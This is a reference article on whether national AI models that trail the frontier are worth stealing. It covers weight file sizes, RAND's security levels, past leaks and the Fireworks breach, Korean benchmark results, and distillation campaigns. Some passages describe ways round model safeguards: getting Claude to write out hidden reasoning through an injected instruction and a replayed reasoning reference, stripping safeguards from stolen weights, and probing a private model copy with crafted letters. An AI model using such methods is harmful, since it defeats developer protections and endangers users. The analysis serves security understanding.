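# Are National AI Models That Trail the Frontier Worth Stealing?

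## What are below-frontier national models, and what does a thief get by stealing one?

A national model is an AI model that a state pays for, lends computing power to or orders to be built, so that the country rather than a foreign company controls it. The wider aim is called AI sovereignty, which *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) defines as a state's capacity to develop, deploy and control AI systems free from foreign dependence or manipulation. Kurosaki cites an index by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, which had counted nearly 130 initiatives in more than 50 countries by January 2026. The index counts initiatives rather than finished models.

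Most existing national models are weaker than the strongest American and Chinese systems. The frontier is the capability level of the world's strongest models at a given date, so a model that matched the best of 2024 is far below the frontier in late 2026.

National models come from different kinds of institutions. Some are state-run research projects, such as Apertus, which two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and published in September 2025. Other governments subsidise a private company. India picked the Bengaluru start-up Sarvam AI in 2025 to build a large model for Indian languages and gave it time on government-funded chips. Some countries have a national champion, a commercial firm that sells its models on the open market and that the state treats as its own. France's is Mistral AI, in which the state investment bank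 Bpifrance holds a stake. Mistral also has American and Dutch shareholders, so it is less strictly national than Apertus.

### Weights, checkpoints and file sizes

All of these projects produce a file of numbers. A language model is a very large calculation that takes in text, split into words and parts of words (tokens), and returns a probability for each possible next token. The numbers that training sets in this calculation are called weights, or parameters. Training starts from random values, then repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction, over trillions of tokens.

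Engineers save copies of a model during training, in case a machine fails or a later change damages it. Each saved copy is a checkpoint, a word people also use for one size within a family of models, such as the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Apertus. The checkpoint at the end of training on general text is the base model, which continues whatever text it receives but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it further on smaller sets of data, to make it answer questions or to make it good at a subject such as tax law. A model trained further on specialised data is a fine-tune. Developers usually add safeguards, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests, late in the process, so they tend to still have a version without them.

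One project can therefore produce dozens of files, and an open-weight release, in which the developer lets anyone download the weights, may include only one or two of them. The question of whether a national model is worth stealing has to be answered separately for each file.

How big they are is a matter of multiplication:

file size = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, or two bytes. They can also round the parameters more coarsely, a step known as quantisation, which shrinks the file but somewhat reduces the model's quality.

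| Storage per parameter | 32 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits (2 bytes) | 64 GB | 2 TB |
| 8 bits (1 byte) | 32 GB | 1 TB |
| 4 bits (half a byte) | 16 GB | 500 GB |

Smaller national models lack a protection that frontier models get from their size. The standard work on protecting model weights is a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, for which researchers interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. They assume that frontier models take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice or stop. That is fair for a trillion-parameter model, which takes up two terabytes, but a 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 gigabytes and fits on a USB stick. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the smaller model takes about eight and a half minutes to copy, while the larger one takes nearly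 four and a half hours. If the owner limits all outgoing traffic to one megabyte per second, the smaller model still gets out in 18 hours. The larger one takes 23 days, and somebody may well notice in that time.

### What the thief has, and what is still missing

Anyone with the file and enough hardware has a working copy as good as the owner's. RAND's researchers list only two things that a thief needs besides the weights. One is computing power to run the model, which they priced in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), compared with a reported $78 million to train GPT-4. The other is the architecture, which includes how many layers the model has, how wide they are and how they connect. RAND's researchers think that a thief might infer this from the weights. The file consists of tables of numbers, and the dimensions of those tables reveal most of the layout.

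The thief also escapes supervision. A company that runs its model on its own servers can log requests, limit them and close accounts. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic, which keeps its Claude models on its own systems, banned and reported accounts whose use of Claude could have supported biological weapons development. No developer can do that for a copy running on somebody else's machines, where the user can also strip out the safeguards. The owner can't take the copy back either. Kurosaki compares this with the 2015 theft of personnel records from the US Office of Personnel Management. He argues that those records were information about a capability, whereas weights are the capability itself. The comparison doesn't quite fit national models, because a state whose weights are copied can still use the original.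 It loses only exclusive access, which it never had if it published the model.

Stealing a model's weights does not give the thief the training code, the raw data (apart from fragments the model has memorised), or the staff's knowledge of which experiments failed and why. The thief can adapt the model with freely available tools, but building its successor takes data, computing power and engineering experience, which the weights do not provide. A rival government that wants its own programme would learn more by hiring three of the engineers. RAND's researchers point out that the architecture is harder to guard than the weights, because many more people need to know it and it is small enough for an engineer to memorise.

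A thief also needs hardware, and a weaker model is easier to run. The 32-billion-parameter model at 16 bits fits into the memory of one 80-gigabyte data-centre chip, and at 4 bits it fits on a good gaming card. The trillion-parameter model at 16 bits needs at least 25 of those data-centre chips for the weights alone. Many more thieves could run the small model than the large one, though it would be less useful to them.

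Someone who legally downloads an open-weight model also gets a working copy and the architecture, and can use the model with nobody watching. The value of stealing a model is therefore marginal value, meaning what the stolen file gives the thief beyond what is available free or cheaply. RAND's study makes the same distinction. It excludes models whose weights nobody considers critical, and it says that securing particular copies of published models no longer has any value.

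Weight theft is easy to confuse with two other ways of taking something from an AI company. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese firms of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. The firms would have obtained an imitation, not the weights. In access theft, which security researchers call LLMjacking, criminals steal a customer's keys to a hosted model and run it, or resell access to it, at the customer's expense. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz traced one stolen key that produced about 800,000 calls in 30 hours. The owner can end this access by cancelling the key, but a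 thief who has copied the weights can keep running the model.

### Who might try, and what would stop them

RAND sorts attackers into five classes by their money, skill and infrastructure, and defines five matching security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system is at a given level if it can probably stop attackers in the corresponding class and all lower ones.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the measures RAND lists |
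|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try every door at random | Access controls, a second login factor, ordinary commercial security products |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic, moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, encrypted; guarded data centres; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; checks for insider threats |
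| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, with hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | The few operations that the most capable states put first | Storage with no connection to outside networks; eight independent layers of defence |

SL2 amounts to applying good industry practice everywhere. It does not cover insiders, whom RAND's researchers call one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. When they wrote in 2024, nobody could reach SL5. The experts mostly agreed on the two lowest levels and disagreed more about the higher ones. For the top levels, some thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

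The scale describes how hard a system is to steal from, not how much security a particular model deserves. RAND's researchers say explicitly that the levels do not imply what outcome anyone should require. If a university consortium publishes its final weights and keeps some checkpoints on a shared computer at SL1, whether it is being careless depends on what the checkpoints are.

### The record of thefts

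In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within days a copy was circulating publicly online. In January 2024 a Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive confirmed that it was theirs and said an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. RAND's study counts these as at least one case, "and arguably two", in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. Both leaks came from people to whom the developer had given the weights, so nobody had to break in. The Mistral leak is also the closest precedent for this subject, because it involved an unreleased model from a national champion.

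As of December 2025, there was no publicly confirmed case of an outsider breaking into a developer's systems and taking a model's weights. But the people who track such thefts mostly watch the leading companies, and the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers only risks that arise at the frontier. A theft from a mid-sized national programme could attract much less attention.

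The statement has needed a qualification since November 2026. On 6 October, Fireworks AI, a Californian company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers, discovered that somebody was using its internal credentials without permission. Its first bulletin said that it had found no evidence of access to models, training data or queries, Infobae reported. On 24 October an intruder came in through an outside cloud provider and reached the company's development machines, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. On 9 November Fireworks revised its account of the first break-in, saying that it had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of customer accounts, as quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The Taiwanese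 journalist 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, describes this as unauthorised access to incomplete model weights.

The seriousness of the theft is hard to judge because "incomplete" could mean checkpoints from unfinished training, which would run, or files with parts missing, which might not. The press accounts do not name the models, and none mentions a national programme or a frontier laboratory's own weights. The motive was probably money, and the models may have been incidental. Greig reports that investigators traced the first break-in to a well-known criminal group, and Fireworks places the breaches in a wave of LLMjacking. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) counts at least nine such platforms that disclosed incidents in October alone. As far as these reports show, nobody has confirmed the theft of a complete frontier model or a national one, but a company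 has now confirmed that criminals accessed parts of its customers' models.

The files were stolen from a supplier, and RAND's researchers warn that good security around the main copy does not help if a less secure copy exists elsewhere. A national programme has such copies if it rents computing power or gives checkpoints to partners for testing.

A clean record may not mean that no model has been stolen. Fireworks took about five weeks to go from "no evidence" to "incomplete models", even though an outside security firm was helping and the thieves were after money. An intelligence service would try harder to stay hidden, and the owner might not notice the theft because copying a file leaves the original intact. Many of the national security experts RAND's researchers interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

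## How far do national models trail, and which can already be downloaded?

Many of the best-known national models are free to download and weaker than other free models, so a stolen copy would have little or no marginal value. Judging how much weaker they are takes some care, because the most often quoted test has changed several times this year.

### What the 184 projects are

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) had nearly 130 initiatives in its index in January. Its *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) raises that count to 184 government-backed projects in 67 countries, 41 of them new in the first half of 2026. The total excludes the United States and China, according to the method note for CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026).

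Most of these projects produce no weights at all. In CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, data centres, supercomputers and other infrastructure make up 59 per cent of the total and models only 32 per cent, or about 63 projects. Of those 63, 25 disclose that they started from somebody else's open-weight model, and 14 of the 25 used Meta's Llama. Another 21 trained a model from scratch. That leaves roughly 17 whose origins are unclear. (CNAS's article puts the from-scratch share at about 40 per cent, which doesn't quite square with 21 out of 63. The difference may lie in how it treats the projects that disclose nothing.)

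Anyone can already download Llama, so a thief who stole a version that a government had fine-tuned on its own language would gain only what the extra training added. A model trained from scratch can't be downloaded unless its developer publishes it. But CNAS judges that all the from-scratch models "lag far behind the frontier", and about two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion.

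### Eleven models

The table lists prominent models from seven countries. The last column includes only Korean teams' scores from August 2026, because scores from other months come from different versions of the test.

| Model | Developer | Released | Parameters | Weights | Score, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motif 3 | Motif Technologies, South Korea | July 2026 | 314 billion | Public | 47 |
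| Solar Open 2 | Upstage, South Korea | July 2026 | 250 billion | Public | 37 |
| A.X K2 | SK Telecom, South Korea | July 2026 | Probably over 600 billion | Public | 35 |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 | LG AI Research, South Korea | July 2026 | Probably over 600 billion | Public | 31 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral AI, France | October 2026 | – | Staged release | – |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral AI, France | December 2025 | 675 billion | Public, Apache 2.0 | – |
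| Apertus | EPFL, ETH Zurich and partners, Switzerland | September 2025 | 70 billion | Public, Apache 2.0 | – |
| Sarvam 105B | Sarvam AI, India | February 2026 | 105 billion | Public, Apache 2.0 | – |
| LLM-jp-3 | National Institute of Informatics, Japan | December 2024 | 172 billion | Public, own licence | – |
| Falcon-H1 | Technology Innovation Institute, United Arab Emirates | May 2025 | 34 billion | Public, own licence | – |
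| SEA-LION v4 | AI Singapore | August 2025 | 27 billion | Public, Gemma licence | – |

Apache 2.0 is a permissive licence that allows commercial use, modification and redistribution. The Japanese, Emirati and Singaporean entries are more than a year old, and their developers may well have published successors. Apertus is also ageing, but the European Open Source AI Index still listed the September 2025 release in its July 2026 update. SEA-LION v4 is a fine-tune of Google's Gemma 3, so it counts as an adapted model rather than one trained from scratch.

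Anyone can download ten of the eleven models. The exception is Mistral Large 4, which Mistral is releasing in stages. Mistral released the weights of its predecessor, Mistral Large 3, at launch, along with those of three smaller models (Mistral AI, *Introducing Mistral 3*, 2025).

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip and AI industries, reports that all four Korean developers published their newest models in July, and that the two start-ups beat the bigger companies with models less than half the size. Motif Technologies' *Motif 3 NVFP4* gives about 314 billion parameters for Motif 3. If the comparison holds for both start-ups, we can infer that the bigger companies' models have more than 628 billion each.

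Motif 3 and Solar Open 2 are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token. Motif 3 uses about 13 billion of its 314 billion parameters, and Upstage's *Solar Open 2* reports 15 billion of 250 billion for its model. This reduces the computation needed to run them, but the hardware still has to hold every parameter. Motif publishes a version at 4 bits per parameter, which takes up roughly 157 gigabytes. Two 80-gigabyte data-centre chips could hold it with almost no room left for the calculation, so a user would want three. Downloading Motif 3 may also provide more than stealing its weights would, because Motif planned to publish its training code and libraries too, according to the Korean business outlet Edaily.

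### Korea's August 2026 evaluation

South Korea offers the clearest measurement of a national programme because its government makes several teams compete and tests them against the rest of the world. The Ministry of Science and ICT launched the contest in 2025 with five teams. In January 2026 it dropped the teams led by Naver Cloud and NC AI, then changed its rules to admit the start-up Motif. On 18 August it announced that LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage had passed the second stage and that Motif had been eliminated.

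*LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI* (Lee, 2026) reports that the four teams averaged 22.5 out of 40 points on benchmarks, 28.8 out of 35 from expert reviewers and 17.6 out of 25 from users, for a total of about 69 out of 100. The ministry withheld the individual totals but gave the gap between the best and worst team in each category, which was 4 points for benchmarks, 2.4 for experts and 5 for users. A different team came first in each category.

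The benchmark score included the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The company Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on every model, covering office work, coding, science and general knowledge, and combines the results into a single number. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif 3 scored 47, Upstage's model 37, SK Telecom's 35 and LG's 31. So the ministry eliminated the model that scored highest of the four, by ten points.

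Motif filed an objection, saying that it was not trying to get back into the contest but wanted detailed scores and the reasoning behind the expert reviews. It also complained that the scoring formula had shrunk its 16-point lead over LG on the index to about four. The index counted for 25 of the 100 points, and 16 per cent of 25 is 4. A team could lose as many as 7.4 points to its rivals in the expert and user scores, so it could lead the index and still finish last. The ministry answered that it wanted practical use as well as raw performance, that it had raised the weight of usability in the expert reviews from 10 points to 15, and that the companies had agreed to the criteria. It promised a decision within 15 days.

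The ministry's account of how far Korea trails depends on Motif's model, which the ministry dropped from the contest. OhmyNews reports the ministry's claim that the gap between the world's best model and Korea's best had narrowed from 19 points to 16. The leader in August was Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, with 63 points according to Artificial Analysis (2026), 16 more than Motif's 47. The three teams that the state kept in the contest were 26, 28 and 32 points behind Claude Opus 5.

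The narrowing itself is also uncertain. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.0 of its index with version 4.1, swapping some of the tests for harder or newer ones and changing the weights. The ministry ran its first evaluation in January and its second in August, so the 19 and the 16 probably come from different versions of the index. The three-point difference is small enough that the change of version may explain it.

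OhmyNews reports that Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world, but that ranking counts only each company's best model, so a company with three models stronger than Motif's takes up one place instead of three. Among open-weight models, OhmyNews puts the best Korean entry at about sixth, while Edaily, writing before the ministry announced its result, had Motif 3 fourth. Stronger models may have come out in between. By OhmyNews's August figure, about five models that were free to download were ahead of the strongest Korean one.

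A model with a low overall score can also be strong in one area. SK Telecom's A.X K2 is 28 points below the leader, yet OhmyNews reports that it reached the gold-medal standard on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad problems and scored 97.1 per cent on a test drawn from AIME 2026, an American competition for school students. LG's model, the lowest of the four, came ninth in the world on the index's measure of how rarely a model makes things up. These respectable results would give a thief a reason to look at the models, but the models are already public.

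The ministry will give the three surviving teams about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in the second half of 2026, up from 768 in the first, and it is considering a separate programme for frontier-level models. The minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, has questioned whether a contest designed a year and a half ago still makes sense when the field changes every three to six months. That pace soon affected Korea's own standing. In August Korea could claim the strongest model outside the United States and China, but on 6 October, seven weeks after the announcement, Artificial Analysis gave that title to France for Mistral Large 4.

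### Scores from different months

Artificial Analysis went through four versions of its index in September. Version 5.0 followed in October with new tests in coding and science, and version 5.0.2 on 24 November. Scores from August and November are therefore not directly comparable.

Comparing scores from different versions of the index can be misleading. Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Mistral Large 3* currently gives Mistral Large 3 a score of 9, far below the 31 that LG's model got in August. But the two scores come from different versions, and the listing dates from after the release of Mistral Large 4. Similarly, Meta's low-cost Muse Ember scored 36 in November, one point below Upstage's 37 in August, but this does not mean the two models are equally capable.

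Scores are more useful when compared within one version. *Recent open weights model launches* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put the best open-weight models three to six points behind the leading closed ones on version 4.0 in late April 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro both scored 54, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 led the closed models with 60, followed by models from Google and Anthropic with 57 each.

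Epoch AI, an American non-profit that tracks AI progress, measures the lag in time instead. In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. That estimate is more than a year old, and an average over many tasks may hide a longer lag on one, such as cyberattacks. On both measures, though, the free alternatives available to a thief are Chinese models not far behind the frontier, and most national models are well behind those.

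Motif 3 is about the hardest case for this argument among the public models because it came close to the leading open-weight group. But it was free to download on the day people began comparing it with them.

### Does a national model win in its own language?

Governments often justify these projects by pointing to languages that American and Chinese companies serve badly. The Artificial Analysis index would mostly miss an advantage in those languages because its tests are in English. Artificial Analysis scores other languages separately with Global-MMLU-Lite, a multiple-choice test with about 400 questions in each of sixteen languages, including Korean, Japanese, Hindi, Arabic and Indonesian, but not Thai, Vietnamese or Kazakh. With so few questions, a model that gets 85 per cent right could score three or four points higher or lower by luck, so a narrow lead on this test is weak evidence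 that a model is better.

A larger Korean test, KMMLU, provides better evidence. It has some 35,000 multiple-choice questions from Korean exams, written in Korean rather than translated. In July 2025 SK Telecom reported that its A.X 4.0 answered 78.3 per cent of them correctly, against 72.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4o. A lead of nearly six points on so many questions isn't luck. But SK Telecom ran the comparison itself, and GPT-4o was a closed model already more than a year old, so the result doesn't settle whether a Korean model beats the best free ones. SK Telecom also didn't build A.X 4.0 from scratch. It took Qwen2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it further on Korean text, which other groups could also do.

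For the newer A.X K2 there is only praise. Lee reports that the ministry rated its Korean as top-tier in August, without a figure.

CNAS describes a more practical case in Switzerland, where the canton of Ticino fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents. CNAS says the fine-tuned model translates them better than Meta's Llama Scout, but again gives no scores, and Llama Scout, published in April 2025, is a weak baseline by the standards of late 2026. A local model with local training could plausibly beat a general one at a local task. But neither the Korean nor the Swiss comparison includes the strongest open-weight models of 2026, so the claim that national models beat the best free alternatives in their own languages remains unproven.

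Suppose the lead were real and about as large as the one SK Telecom reported. A foreign intelligence service could benefit from better Korean when sorting intercepted messages, translating stolen documents, or writing to a target in prose that a native speaker wouldn't question. But it could get the same skill by downloading A.X K2. If that wasn't good enough, it could fine-tune a stronger free model on the Korean messages it has already collected, which would suit the job better than exam questions or newspaper text. For Korean, Japanese, Hindi or Arabic, I don't think a few extra points would justify a break-in.

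A national model is more likely to be worth stealing if its language has little public text. For Khmer, Guaraní or Romansh, a government's archives may be the largest collection of text, and a model trained on them could handle the language better than any free model. But if the developer publishes the weights, nobody needs to steal them. A private fine-tune like Ticino's would be a greater concern if the canton trained it on its own papers, because a thief might want any papers it had memorised more than its ability in Italian.

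## Why steal a model weaker than one that is free?

The case against stealing most national models is that better ones are free. Anyone can legally download a capable model from Moonshot, DeepSeek or Xiaomi in an afternoon, with documentation and ready-made software to run it. A thief who breaks into a Korean, Swiss or Indian developer gets a weaker model with no help running it, and may face a police investigation.

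The cost of building a model is a poor guide to what a thief would gain by stealing it. Sella Nevo, who directs RAND's Meselson Center, discusses the theft of frontier weights in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. The weights are the product of everything expensive about training, including the chips, the data and the improvements in method, so stealing them saves at least hundreds of millions of dollars. The thief saves that much only if there is no cheaper way to get an equally good model. South Korea may have spent a great deal on SK Telecom's A.X K2, but a thief would save almost nothing by copying it, because a better model is free to download.

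Even a thief who wants something better than the best free model can wait for a free one to match it, which Epoch AI estimates takes about three months. A state hacking group that spends half a year breaking into a university's computing centre also loses time it could have spent on a frontier laboratory or a foreign ministry. Its best tools are software flaws that nobody has reported yet, and each use of one risks revealing it.

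This argument holds for most of the files that national programmes produce, but some thieves want the weights for reasons other than having a good model.

### What thieves want from a model

A foreign intelligence service that only wants to run a model can download a free one and run it just as privately. A rival company that wants to build products on a model can do the same, if the free model was released under Apache 2.0. The company also has more to lose by stealing. A developer can train its model to give a particular answer to a secret phrase, then type the phrase into any service it suspects of using a stolen copy. A company caught that way would lose customers and probably lose a lawsuit too.

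Criminals would want to sell the weights, but nobody has much reason to pay for a model worse than a free one. They could instead threaten to publish the weights unless the developer pays, but this wouldn't work on a developer that publishes its weights anyway. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attacks by people Anthropic suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and demands payment for not leaking it. Once inside a company, attackers like these typically go straight to the databases and look for customer records. The suspected affiliates also stole keys to AI services, and one of them used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. So they did want a strong model, and they got it by stealing access. Anthropic can observe only criminals who use Claude, though, so its evidence would not include a gang that ran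 its own model.

Rival developers might want to learn from the weights. Stolen weights reveal a model's architecture, but so do the weights of a free model, and many open-weight developers publish a technical report explaining their design choices. A competitor could learn a little more from an unpublished model, such as how good the other company's next release will be. That is ordinary industrial espionage, and the information loses its value on the day of the release.

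For misuse, such as planning cyberattacks or weapons, a stolen national model adds danger only if it can help with a task that no free model can manage, whatever its overall ranking. If a free model can already help, anyone able to strip the safeguards from the stolen model can strip them from the free one, which is more capable overall. Nevo made a related point when Rodriguez asked him whether stolen weights lose their value once the next generation of models arrives. He answered that this matters for economic competition, but that he worries most about somebody using a model "to do something terrible", which a better model a few months later doesn't prevent.

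A hostile service may also want the model mainly to attack the people who use it. Suppose a tax office relies on a national model to read letters from the public. With a copy of that exact model, an attacker can privately test thousands of letters until one makes the model approve a false refund or reveal another taxpayer's details. The weights let a program calculate which changes of wording push the model toward the answer the attacker wants. An attacker can do all of this with a free download if the office uses the published version, but only some of it if the office uses a private fine-tune.

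Activists would want to publish a stolen model, either because they think models should be free or because they want to embarrass the developer. Those who believe in free models have no reason to break into a project that already gives its model away. But a government that promises its citizens a model under national control would look foolish if a hostile group posted an internal version online, whether the model was good or mediocre. A foreign intelligence service could do the same under an activist's name. Leaked emails would probably do more damage, however, and are usually easier to get.

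### A rough account of marginal value

These motives can be put into one sum, which is a device of this reference and not a formula from the research literature:

marginal value = (capability advantage over the best free model × months until a free model matches it) + sensitive data in the weights + knowledge of a system others rely on + the option of staying inside the developer − cost and risk of exposure

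The capability advantage should be measured on the task the thief cares about. If the stolen model is worse than a free one, the advantage is zero rather than negative, because the thief would use the free model. For a frontier model, the advantage is positive. In late April 2026, the best closed model led the best open-weight ones by six points on the Artificial Analysis index. If free models needed three months to catch up, the total advantage would be 6 × 3 = 18 point-months. That figure is generous because it assumes the lead stays at six points until free models catch up in one jump. If they closed the gap steadily, the total would be nine.

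The sum doesn't produce a price, because point-months can't be converted into the value of a leaked cabinet paper, but it is useful for seeing which terms are zero.

A.X K2 scored 35 on the index in August 2026, when Motif 3 was free and scored 47. A.X K2's advantage was therefore 35 − 47 = −12, which counts as zero. The number of months it held an advantage is also zero, because a free model had already passed it. A lead in Korean wouldn't change that, because A.X K2's published file is a free model.

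The other terms depend on which file the thief takes. The table compares the published A.X K2 with a hypothetical private version that SK Telecom has trained further on a ministry's documents.

| Term | Published A.X K2 | Imaginary private version for a ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Capability × months | Zero | Zero in general, perhaps small on the ministry's own work |
| Sensitive data in the weights | Zero, because anyone can already search the public copy | Possibly large |
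| Knowledge of a system others rely on | Zero, for the same reason | Real, if officials use this exact version |
| Staying inside the developer | Same for both | Same for both |
| Cost and risk of exposure | Same for both, or nearly | Same for both, or nearly |

The two models would score about the same on a general test, but only the private one's weights could justify a break-in. The difference comes from the ministry's documents and the officials who use the model.

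An intruder who broke into SK Telecom and found only published weights could still keep the access and wait for something better. A government-led investigation found in 2025 that hackers had been in the company's network for years and had copied SIM-card data for most of its subscribers. They were probably after the phone network, but they could have reached a model team working for the same company.

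The effort needed to steal a model is harder to judge, and it may be less than the argument against theft assumes. Nevo calls the software and hardware used for machine learning "shockingly insecure", worse than other kinds of software infrastructure. He blames the rush to market, unaudited chip firmware, and training software that depends on huge numbers of outside components. A national programme with a small security staff is unlikely to be more secure than the companies he had in mind.

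For an intruder who is already inside, copying another 64 gigabytes adds almost no work and only a little risk of detection, so even a small chance that the file contains something useful is reason enough to take it. The thief may not know which checkpoint is the valuable one and may copy them all to sort out later. So even if weaker weights aren't worth a break-in, someone who broke in for customer records can still steal them.

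Whether the capability term stays at zero also depends on other companies continuing to give strong models away. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, a July 2026 newsletter, says that Chinese companies tend to release their weights "for now, at least". If Beijing or the companies ended these releases, the best free model would stop improving, and an unpublished national model could overtake it within a year or two while still far behind the frontier.

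### Copying a better model through its answers

For a rival that wants frontier ability, distilling a strong model by collecting and filtering its answers is cheaper than stealing a weak one. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters investigation from November 2026 based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes an early example. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a smaller OpenAI model to produce 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen.

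The most valuable material is the reasoning a model writes before it answers, which American companies now hide or summarise. According to Anthropic, Alibaba's staff added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning as ordinary text. Claude also returns a coded reference to its hidden reasoning. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved this reference, opened a new session and got Claude to turn it back into the full text.

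Anthropic alleges very large distillation campaigns. It first published figures in February 2026, when *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* named three companies and counted more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it was accusing seven companies.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude, February disclosure | Exchanges with Claude, September disclosure |
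|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | Over 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | Over 400,000, 20 days in March and April |

Anthropic says the seventh company, SenseTime, bought transcripts from data vendors. The periods differ, so the columns don't measure growth exactly. Not every exchange became training data. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi or DeepSeek.

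The US agencies' allegations go back further. In their advisory of 8 September, the agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens since at least late 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news service that covers government technology. On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

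Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic says it is highly confident, having matched network addresses, account data and, in some cases, the public profiles of senior staff. But it hasn't published the logs, and it competes with the companies it accuses. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* reports that Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. It also covers newer claims that Moonshot and DeepSeek trained their latest models on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Those claims rest largely on anonymous sources, and no technical records are public.

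One allegation looks weaker than the rest. In July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to make Kimi K3. A Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, pointed out that Fable 5 became public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July, only two weeks later, as Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*. The US agencies still repeated the claim about Fable 5 in September, according to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026). Anthropic's own account of Moonshot's campaign, published that month, names its older Opus models but not Fable 5. Moonshot may well have distilled Claude, but probably not in the way Kratsios described.

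People who accept that distillation happened still disagree about how much it helped. A US official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, data and model design. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, argues that data from frontier models gives a developer a useful head start on reasoning but that Chinese progress would not slow much without it.

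Nathan Lambert, who worked on the fully open Olmo 3 models, tried to quantify the benefit of distillation in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written in response to Anthropic's February figures. He considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. For Moonshot and MiniMax together, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of training. A similar data set for Olmo 3 had 20 billion. He still didn't think the distilled data was crucial to the companies' results. Anthropic later attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, which on the same assumption would come to between 1.5 and 3.8 trillion tokens. Lambert's February estimate predates this campaign, by far the largest, although a data set that big would bring diminishing returns.

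Lambert returned to the subject in *How distillation is used today*, written after the release of Kimi K3. He argues that copied answers matter less than they used to because developers now get more of a model's ability from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks itself and training rewards the successful attempts. Another company's answers can't replace those attempts. He also points out that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, and that an open-weight model may be easier to learn from because developers can modify it.

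That last point applies to national models. A developer can distil a free model without fake accounts, and often without breaking any terms. American companies may already do so. The Tom's Hardware article *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its model Inkling.

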